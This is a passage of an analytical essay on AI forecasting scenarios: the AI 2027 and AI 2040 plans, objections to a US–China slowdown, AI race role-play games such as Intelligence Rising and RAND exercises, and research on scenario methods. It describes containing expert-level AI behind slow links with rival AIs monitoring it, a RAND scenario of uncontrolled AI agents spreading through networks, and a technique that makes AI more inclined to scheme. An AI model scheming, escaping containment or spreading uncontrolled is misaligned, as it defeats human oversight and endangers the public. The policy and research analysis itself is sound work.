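The forecast dates depend heavily on whether the modeller assumes superexponential growth. If, for example, the first doubling took six months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. The curve would then reach tasks of unlimited length within five years, whatever their starting length. If each doubling took only 5 percent less time, the limit would move to ten years, and if every doubling took the same time, the curve would never reach unlimited length. It is hard to distinguish these cases from a few years of noisy measurements, so much of the forecast comes from the modeller's judgment about which curve to draw.

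Kokotajlo's dates have moved. In July 2026, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. In its version of 2028, people still have to manage the coding agents, though Kokotajlo expects real progress to be a bit faster. The gap between these dates and 2027 is not an exact measure of error, because the dates are for different milestones and 2027 was never the team's median. Still, anyone who planned for superhuman AI in 2027 should probably now allow more time.

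Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, found parts of the scenario reminiscent of a thriller, and his *The “AI 2027” Scenario* calls it "undeniably vivid". That vividness is a reason for caution, because each added detail makes a story less probable even when it makes the story more convincing. On the more technical question of whether an intelligence explosion would happen, Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, allows that a shortage of computing power might prevent AI research from speeding itself up.

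Kokotajlo argues that people who expect a plateau have a terrible record. He says they have predicted for years that AI would soon stop improving, and that each time they named an obstacle, such as common sense or causal reasoning, AI overcame it within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining obstacle is that AI needs far more examples than people do to learn a task. But he doubts this would hold back AI research itself, where companies can record thousands of employees and run huge numbers of automated experiments. His argument is strong against claims that AI will never be able to do some particular thing, but weaker against Davidson's possibility, because even a brilliant automated researcher may have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

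### Working back from 2040

*AI 2027* was meant as a prediction, whereas the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the proposal as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

The published story runs forward, year by year, like its predecessor. It is closer to backcasting because its authors chose the decisions for where they would lead. As Alexander explains, the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart the Americans when that pays. The logic of the plan is easiest to see in reverse:

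1. In 2040, people give trustworthy AI the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.
2. Before that, researchers must have learned how to make AI trustworthy.
3. This takes years of work, most of it by AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, which people must be able to contain.
4. To get those years, the United States and China must both stay under a common ceiling on capability.
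5. Neither will stay under it without checking on the other, so each must know where the other's chips are and what they are doing.
6. Checking requires monitoring technology that, in Alexander's estimate, would take one to two years to get ready.
7. Someone therefore has to start building it before there is any agreement to monitor.

The last step is easy to miss when working forward, because nobody in 2026 has an obvious reason to take it. Kokotajlo advises today's engineers to build and test such devices.

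### The steps of Plan A

In the story, AI becomes the main issue in the American election of 2028, and the new president proposes a joint regime to China. The Chinese government accepts because it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the large amounts of power that data centres need. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. Each side then inspects the other's data centres.

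Four principles govern what happens next:

- **Buying time.** Governments forbid AI research from running away through automation.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, while conversations with customers stay private. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* regards this as the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate.
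- **Diffusion.** Companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so no single one can dominate.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power built since it began, so that a new race would not start from a far more dangerous position.

In the early 2030s the two countries jointly raise the limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI matches the best human experts, and use vast numbers of these systems for alignment research. Because the countries don't assume the systems are trustworthy, they keep them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor them.

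This "slowdown" would still be the fastest change in history. Countries cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Everyone else can live on a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thinks the economic argument isn't great even if you accept the technological one.

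Around 2040, people hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI. For example, an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them without good reason, while human leaders would still make policy. The intelligence explosion comes soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is only for narrative flow. If the AI systems said in 2040 that they needed until 2100 to be sure of doing it safely, he would give them until 2100. So the year in the title is much less firm than it looks, as it was with *AI 2027*.

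Alexander also explains why the plan is not slower. Arms-control agreements tend to fall apart, and the last major one between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might gain a decisive advantage after a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may also become possible on ordinary university hardware, which inspectors could never track.

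The team wrote shorter scenarios for four other choices open to the president:

| Plan | What the United States does | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | Lets companies race through the intelligence explosion | Race |
| C ("burn the lead") | Adds safeguards that cost a few months at most | Race |
| B | Adds similar safeguards and tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage | Race and conflict |
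| A | Slows down, with superintelligence in 2040 | Verified deal |
| S ("shut it all down") | Stops development | Deal |

In the stories for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the Americans refuse to let China check whether the US is complying. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

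### Dividing up space

An epilogue and a supplement cover what happens after 2040, when governments consult their superintelligent advisers and settle who owns the rest of the universe. Alexander says the team kept this out of the main text because discussing which type of auction to use for galaxies might put off officials in Washington.

The epilogue matters to a study of long-run outcomes because it contains the only part of the plan meant to last indefinitely. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that, in the epilogue, wealth from before AGI turns into permanent property rights. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, leaving an underclass that is rich by 2026 standards but can never catch up. This would be a form of lock-in through voluntary sales. The critic still ranks the scenario as a whole among the best few percent of realistic futures, so the complaint is about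 what people should accept as a default once the danger has passed.

In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, a reader asked why the negotiators don't have their AI advisers work out what an ideal civilisation would look like before dividing up space. One author agreed that this would basically be right, but said the team had wanted to sketch something more concrete. The author also conceded that AI might not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought and written about this more carefully. This is a large concession because the epilogue relies on AI advice for the questions that would be hardest to reopen.

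### Objections to the slowdown

Davidson's "dry tinder" objection is that it is dangerous to pause one ingredient of AI progress while another piles up. Plan A holds back software but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than without the plan, so a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

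How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world already was. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, speeding it up adds little risk. But if a chip shortage would have prevented one, Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

The scenario already includes an answer to this objection, called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them encrypted permission. Forethought's essay accepts the logic but doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If China caught the Americans cheating, it would have to destroy their data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then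 make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also give AI systems power over an act of war years before the plan calls for trusting them with it.

Davidson would rather begin by freezing the supply of chips and letting software advance slowly. Governments could add chips later if they changed their minds, but they would find it very hard to demolish chips that were already making people rich. However, software leaks more easily to secret projects, and adding computing power is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than improving software. Davidson is unsure which approach is better and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

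A commenter in the online discussion wanted to go further and destroy the chip factories, along with the machines needed to build new ones. If the deal then broke down, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips, almost irrelevant under Plan A, could be decisive if hardly anyone else had chips. The commenter thought that spies would probably find such a project. The author acknowledged that neither of them had a decisive argument.

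Transparency raises a different problem, because nobody can take back a published discovery. Governments can destroy a data centre and return to something like the old balance of power, but rivals will still know how to train the models. Davidson points out that China would keep its gains in algorithms even if every new data centre were gone. Companies would also have to publish techniques that regulators then banned, so anyone who broke the ban could start using all of them at once. Kokotajlo himself qualifies the fourth principle, saying that perhaps not all of the progress would be reversible. He argues for openness because secrecy lets companies hide unsafe practices and the values they are giving to their AI. That is a good reason to let inspectors into the laboratories, but a weaker reason to publish the results.

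Another commenter feared that researchers would eventually publish an algorithm so efficient that it produced superintelligence on modest hardware, beyond the reach of any inspector, and wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge as they have restricted knowledge of radar and nuclear weapons. An author answered that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if there were enough political will and a way to reduce the harm. The authors had also hoped that companies would invest less in new algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret. According to a participant in the discussion, Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has since accepted that slowing algorithmic progress will depend mostly on regulation. Transparency, which was supposed to make regulation easier, now seems to need regulation to be safe.

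The plan is also vague about disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how national regulators would control companies, but gives the two governments no procedure for settling what those regulators should forbid. Countries about to make their economies so vulnerable to each other would reasonably want a milder remedy than destroying data centres.

### Political will and missing causes

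Semafor's columnist thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed, and asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity might be easier to sell. He said the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. Alexander acknowledges that the United States acts wisely in the scenario by "narrative fiat", but the authors also hope that AI forecasting tools will help voters and politicians see where each policy leads.

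This is a legitimate way to write a recommendation. If the authors had let the United States behave as they expect it to, they would have written another *AI 2027*. But the story therefore cannot show how a government would come to want the plan. One reader of the announcement argued that if voters feared AI companies as much as they do in the story, a president would be more likely to take the companies over than to let them keep operating under a treaty with China. The authors worked hard on China's motives because they required China to behave believably. They had less reason to look for this gap on the American side, where they had already decided things would go well.

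Kokotajlo has since revised one step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China. This change makes the step easier for the first president involved, who could begin without a treaty, but that president would still have to be willing to act.

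Writing forward is a better way to find such gaps, because each event needs a cause in the period before it. The commenter who wanted to destroy the chip factories tested Plan A's regulators by writing a short scenario about them. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use, and some academics suspect the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about an ocean data centre that is harming fish. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. A month later there are signs that the technique makes AI more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a conference about the fish and a war in the Middle East.

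The commenter concluded that regulators could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. That number comes from a made-up story and deserves no more trust than the dates in Plan A. But the story shows a specific way the plan could fail without anyone breaking the treaty. The authors could test this possibility by working out how many inspectors each country would need and how quickly it could train them.

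## Exploring scenarios through role-play

One person wrote the story about the fish and the overworked regulator, and decided what everyone in it would do. A lone author tends, often without noticing, to make actors behave as the plot requires. If China has to sign a treaty in the next chapter, the author will find the Chinese leader a reason to sign. In a role-playing game, someone else plays the Chinese leader, wants China to do well, and doesn't know what the Americans are planning. The author still chooses the opening situation and the rules but no longer controls the plot.

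### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI. Shahar Avin and others in Oxford and Cambridge tried a loose version in 2017 and had turned it into a structured game by 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. They took almost 200 hours in total, an average of four to five hours each.

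Usually 8 to 12 people play, in four teams. Two teams are the governments of the United States and China, and the other two are technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team has a budget, some capacity for AI research, and scores for soft power, hard (military) power and cyber power. A turn represents two years and runs roughly as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
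2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which it can make up freely. China might blockade Taiwan, for example, or the United States might offer more visas to AI researchers.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects.
4. The teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's, and may keep some of their own secret even afterwards.
5. The facilitator works out the results of all the choices together and narrates what happens.

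The limit of two actions means that a government busy with an election has to neglect something else.

Research follows a technology tree, a fixed map of which inventions must come before others. The tree has two lanes, one for language and understanding of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research raises a team's level in a lane and unlocks applications, such as autonomous weapons or software that finds security flaws. Some applications bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Safety research draws on the same capacity as everything else. The fourth and highest level contains "radically transformative AI", which is either an AGI that pursues goals or a broad set of AI services.

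Dice rolls settle many uncertain events, including cyberattacks and the American election held every second turn. The facilitator decides when a roll is necessary and what should affect it. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. Complete nationalisation is easier in China. Facilitators differ somewhat in how they handle such cases.

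The game usually ends when at least one team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offers that team the chance to wait. If it goes ahead, a roll decides whether the system is safe. When several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 percent with one system but about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) with three.

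### What happened in 43 games

When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, while often leaving their own safety work until the end. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. But the teams also had victory conditions to meet, the session was nearly over, and no real lives depended on the roll. The result is probably better evidence of the pressure to race than of what a company's directors would do if lives were at stake.

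Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events, and teams that had neglected security often realized this too late. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. Losing the chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and made the world less stable.

In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a state with no guarantee of independence may see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence. They often saw careful safety work wasted because a state started a conflict to keep its adversary's values from being locked in. This matters for long-run scenarios because a state that believes an outcome will be permanent may start a war to prevent it, even if the belief is wrong.

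The experience convinced the facilitators that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical. It also made them more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under such an agreement, because they consider this far better than a global catastrophe. They acknowledge that the winner could break its promise. Preventing this would require safeguards inside the AI systems, and each side would have to let the other inspect its most sensitive technology.

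Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Rivals coordinated in almost all the games that went well. Pausing before the final level also helped, although Gruetzemacher's team thinks such a pause may be less realistic.

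Players often refused to believe that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators suspect that the players lacked imagination, and cite the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent. Role-play therefore has its own bias, because a group can reject a future that a lone author could explore.

### How good the evidence is

These patterns come from the memories of three facilitators, all of whom helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. A colleague who had run none of the games gave them these forms to reread. Each facilitator then listed observations alone, and they sorted the lists together. This is better than informal reminiscence, but the three had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The paper also reports most of the findings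 with phrases like "usually" or "in quite a few games", without a count.

The players largely selected themselves. Most belonged to groups that had heard about the game by word of mouth and arranged to play it. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Of the 35 games played in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

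Some role-play findings are very doubtful because players found some roles harder to play than others. The facilitators report that China generally acted more predictably and responsibly than the United States, and that elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican tended to end badly for the world. But the players came mainly from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The results are reasonable evidence of how such players imagine Beijing and the Republican Party, but they are very weak evidence of how either would behave.

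The rules also produced some of the results. The designers deliberately let companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and in most games companies did outpace governments. They also made technology advance faster than their own median estimates, partly to help players see rapid progress as possible, though they later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate. Startups appear only as occasional shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that small firms were building many of the best systems.

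Much of this is reasonable in a game meant mainly for teaching. A player whose game ended in disaster because someone stole a model will probably remember to ask about security. But the same design makes the game a poor way to estimate how often models will be stolen.

### RAND's Infinite Potential exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and put players in the middle of a crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy on AGI to develop through crises rather than mainly in advance, so they want to know what officials would wish they had prepared. Each exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation, and has 10 to 16 participants, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge. In some exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator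 plays the National Security Advisor. In others, they draw on their own experience instead. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of these simulations.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set about a week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's computer networks for no known reason. Across four runs, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure, and an advance plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

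Another scenario shows how much the advice from a role-play can depend on who takes part. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

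In November 2026, RAND published *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), a report on economic disruption. It draws on 26 games played from April 2025 to May 2026 by participants from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In the second, players acted as business and civil society leaders, according to a summary that the discussion site Society Speaks (2026) reposted.

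Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Because the games were about severe disruption, the players' near-unanimity is weak evidence of whether it will happen, but better evidence that people from quite different institutions do not trust existing safety nets to cope if it does.

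RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven related games in which China exploits American anger over AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. But they were explaining a campaign that was scripted as part of the scenario. The report recommends retraining workers, obtaining credible safety commitments from AI companies, and deciding in advance which agency leads the response. It also calls for governments to see more of what AI developers are doing and to identify attackers faster, much as the Robot Insurgency players did.

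Part of this agreement comes from the format. The exercises were set up to find out which issues players needed to understand, which capabilities they lacked, and which "playbooks", or response plans, someone should write, so naturally players kept asking for capabilities and playbooks. Their specific requests are more useful. For example, players asked for secure communications that would still work if AI agents had compromised the ordinary networks.

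The reports may also share games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also covers 26 games, and one of its five scenarios is also Business and Civil Society. The periods overlap, so adding the two totals could count some games twice.

### Working back from two versions of 2030

A workshop in Washington on 29–30 July 2026 combined this kind of exercise with backcasting. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, organised it with the Windfall Trust, which works on the economic effects of AI. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, written shortly before the event, describes a plan for people from unions, industry and civil society to imagine themselves in each of two versions of 2030, then work out what to start doing in 2026.

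In the "Slow" version, AI improves at a decreasing rate and mostly affects office work. More people have too little work, short contracts or unpredictable incomes, but the unemployment figures stay low enough that governments do nothing. In the "Fast" version, AI and robotics advance quickly. Jobs disappear faster than new ones emerge, and asset owners receive the gains before governments can adapt tax and welfare systems. Both versions draw partly on the OECD's trajectories.

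The slow version is probably more useful for finding policies that people overlook, because the mass unemployment in the other version would force governments to respond anyway. But workers do badly in both. A third version, in which AI spreads widely and wages rise, would have let participants ask which policies help bring that about and which would be wasteful if things were going well.

The organisers also planned to bring a list of draft recommendations on subjects like taxation, public investment and worker power, and to ask participants what was missing. Starting from a list saves time, but participants will probably spend more effort improving it than thinking of alternatives. The Windfall Trust was to publish a detailed report on the scenarios in the autumn of 2026, and Partnership on AI was to publish recommendations by the end of the year.

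### What a game can and cannot show

Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the games, describes them as a "growing empirical base" for understanding the human side of AGI policy. That is a fair description of what they show about how people reason when they face an unfamiliar crisis with little time, but it doesn't extend to how likely the crises are or how they would end.

If the designer of a role-play game decides that an AI system is safe when a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, about half of the deployments will be safe, even over a thousand games. Playing more games would give a more precise estimate of the designer's assumption, but it wouldn't show whether the assumption was right. The same is true, though less obviously, of assumptions about how easy it is to steal a model or how quickly governments act.

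A single game can still reveal an option or a conflict that the designers missed. If a player finds a new way to cheat on a treaty, the people drafting a real treaty need an answer to it, even if it came up only once. Experts can also easily check whether the trick would work outside the game. But the treaty may still have a flaw if no player finds one, because a few people playing for a few hours will miss a great deal.

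Games are much less informative about the long run. The Robot Insurgency exercise covers about a week. Intelligence Rising covers years, but it usually stops when someone deploys the most advanced AI, and then a die roll and the facilitator's closing story determine whether humanity flourishes. Players don't act out the decades afterwards, when institutions would either correct a bad outcome or make it permanent.

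Comparing games played under different rules would be more informative than counting outcomes under one set. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that policy gamers already have a type of game that varies the conditions to see how decisions change. For example, researchers could run 20 games in which the United States and China can inspect each other's data centres and 20 in which they cannot, with similar players in both. If treaties collapsed in 5 games of the first group and 15 of the second, that would be some evidence that inspections help, although the collapse rates of 25 and 75 percent would not be forecasts. The facilitators would have to let players work out how risky cheating was. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator tells players how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort went into verification, so the rules would partly determine the result.

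## What the evidence says about scenario methods

Running games with and without inspections would show whether inspections matter inside the game, but not whether scenarios are worth building. People who recommend scenarios claim that they predict events well, that working through them improves judgement, and that organisations which use them make better decisions. Any of these claims can be true without the others. Readers might learn to be less sure of themselves from a scenario that gets every date wrong, and a planning team's judgement might improve without leading to better decisions because the minister ignores the team.

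### Why detailed stories seem likely

To predict well, a scenario has to get a whole chain of events right. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. With twenty such steps, it falls to about 12 percent. But a reader who finds each step convincing will probably be much more confident in the whole scenario than that.

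Convincing details can hide this loss of probability and lead people into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment on 115 people who had attended a forecasting congress in Istanbul the year before. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

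The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since relations might also break down for some other reason. But the forecasters' average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both, using geometric means to limit the influence of a few high answers. The effect was smaller for a question about American oil consumption. The forecasters gave a 30 percent fall in consumption a 0.22 percent chance, and the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36 percent chance.

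Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps the people who read about Poland thought of a danger that the others had overlooked, in which case the mistake was the low estimate for the suspension alone. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Reminding people of overlooked causes is also one of the main purposes of a scenario. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

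A change of wording makes the fallacy less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65 percent gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked other students for the number of men out of 100, only 25 percent did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that this kind of wording can make many such biases disappear. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Scenario writers could easily do the same by asking readers to picture 100 worlds like this one and count how many are still following the story after each step. In the ten-step story, the count would be 90, 81 and 73 after the first three steps and 35 after the last. This might work less well than it did with the health survey, because nobody can actually count the worlds.

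An outcome can be likely even when every story that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose twenty different stories end in human extinction, each has a 2 percent chance of coming true, and no two can both happen. Extinction then has at least a 40 percent chance. A weak step in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* is therefore a good reason to doubt that story, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction. The same applies to hopeful stories. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make people underrate outcomes that can come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. For example, a plan consisting of the ten steps above has a 65 percent chance of failing, even though each step has only a 10 percent chance of going wrong.

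### The record of long-range prediction

Researchers have rarely been able to check predictions over decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some reaching to 2022. Specialists beat other forecasters at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage.

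These results depend a good deal on luck. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, and vanished when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. Even 25 years of forecasts contain too few big events to show firmly whether specialists do better. Borders and nuclear arsenals also change rarely, which makes them easier to predict than most things. The findings are still a reasonable reply to the view that long-term forecasting is impossible, which Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) defend in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. They argue that the world keeps producing new kinds of change that past trends do not contain. Their argument is much stronger for advanced AI than for borders.

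AI scenarios have hardly any track record. Most of the grading of *AI 2027* so far has come from its own authors. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters with a good record on questions that resolve within a year may do badly on a vague question about 2040. No one knows whether to trust AI researchers or skilled forecasters more.

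Sarma's team also worries about the models behind many AI scenarios, which typically come from one person or a small team. Other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the models' results, look for coding errors, or test how much the results change when an assumption does. Climate and economic models routinely undergo these checks. Such checks could reveal that a predicted date for AGI depends almost entirely on one doubtful number, though they wouldn't show when AGI will arrive.

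Scenario writers can partly get around the wait by predicting intermediate results, such as test scores, but tests become less informative over time. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was supposed to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and the best models soon scored nearly the same as one another. Some models had probably also seen the questions in training. In one check, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 percent of the time. A scenario that correctly predicts such a score may therefore still be wrong about what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues put more trust in trends in computing power and investment, though these measure inputs to AI rather than results.

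### Effects on judgement

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios make people better at thinking about the future, which they could do even if they were poor predictions. He asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, such as Quebec seceding from Canada, and then judge how likely each was. The outcomes excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but after the exercise they added up to more.

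Suppose an expert considers three possible futures for a country. She imagines how the government might survive, and that seems 50 percent likely. Then she imagines a coup, which seems 40 percent likely, and a civil war, which seems 35 percent likely. Each number looks sensible by itself, but they add up to 125 percent. She can fix the total by dividing each number by 1.25, which gives 40, 32 and 28 percent. But if she imagined the coup more vividly than the others, its share will still be too large.

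Open-minded experts did worse in these exercises. Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes are usually better forecasters. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds about 59 percent as much as probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. But foxes could see some truth in every scenario, so their probabilities added up to a total further above 100 percent than hedgehogs' did. This is awkward for scenario planners, who want people to be open to many futures.

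Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reached a more favourable conclusion. He ran two experiments on people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs were consistent. An example of a confidence range is being 90 percent sure that next year's oil price will be between $60 and $80. Most people make such ranges too narrow. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios help by using one set of biases to counteract another. The conjunction fallacy makes unusual futures seem more likely, which counteracts overconfidence in the expected one.

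The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose an official gives business as usual a 90 percent chance and a major disruption 10 percent. After a scenario exercise she says 80 and 40 percent, or 67 and 33 once she scales them to total 100. The exercise has greatly improved her estimate if the true chance of disruption was 30 percent, but made it worse if the true chance was 10 percent. Scenarios therefore probably help people who have hardly considered that things could change, and mislead people who already worry too much. They are more likely to help a finance ministry that has never thought about AI than a group of researchers who have spent years discussing extinction.

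There is little other evidence of this kind. Phadnis (2017) searched the literature and found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managerial judgement, all with students. Two of them, Schoemaker's and a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, looked at confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report a larger experiment, run from 2011 to 2012, that tested whether scenario training improves forecasts. They randomly divided about 1,600 volunteers into groups. Some received 45 minutes of scenario training, some received probability training, and some received neither. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences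 between a forecast and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. Among people who worked alone, the average score in the first week of a question (lower is better) was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle weeks, scenario training made no difference (0.40 either way), while probability training lowered the score to 0.36. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training.

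This is the best evidence that learning to think in scenarios improves judgement, but the benefit is small and its cause is unclear. The training encouraged people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. The warnings may have produced most of the improvement. The questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, so the result may not apply to scenarios about the 2030s, let alone later centuries.

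### Effects on decisions

Many organisations evidently believe that scenarios help them. By 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, said they used scenario planning. Companies that planned further ahead used it more, which makes comparisons between companies hard to interpret. If scenario users were more profitable, the reason might be that they think about the long term.

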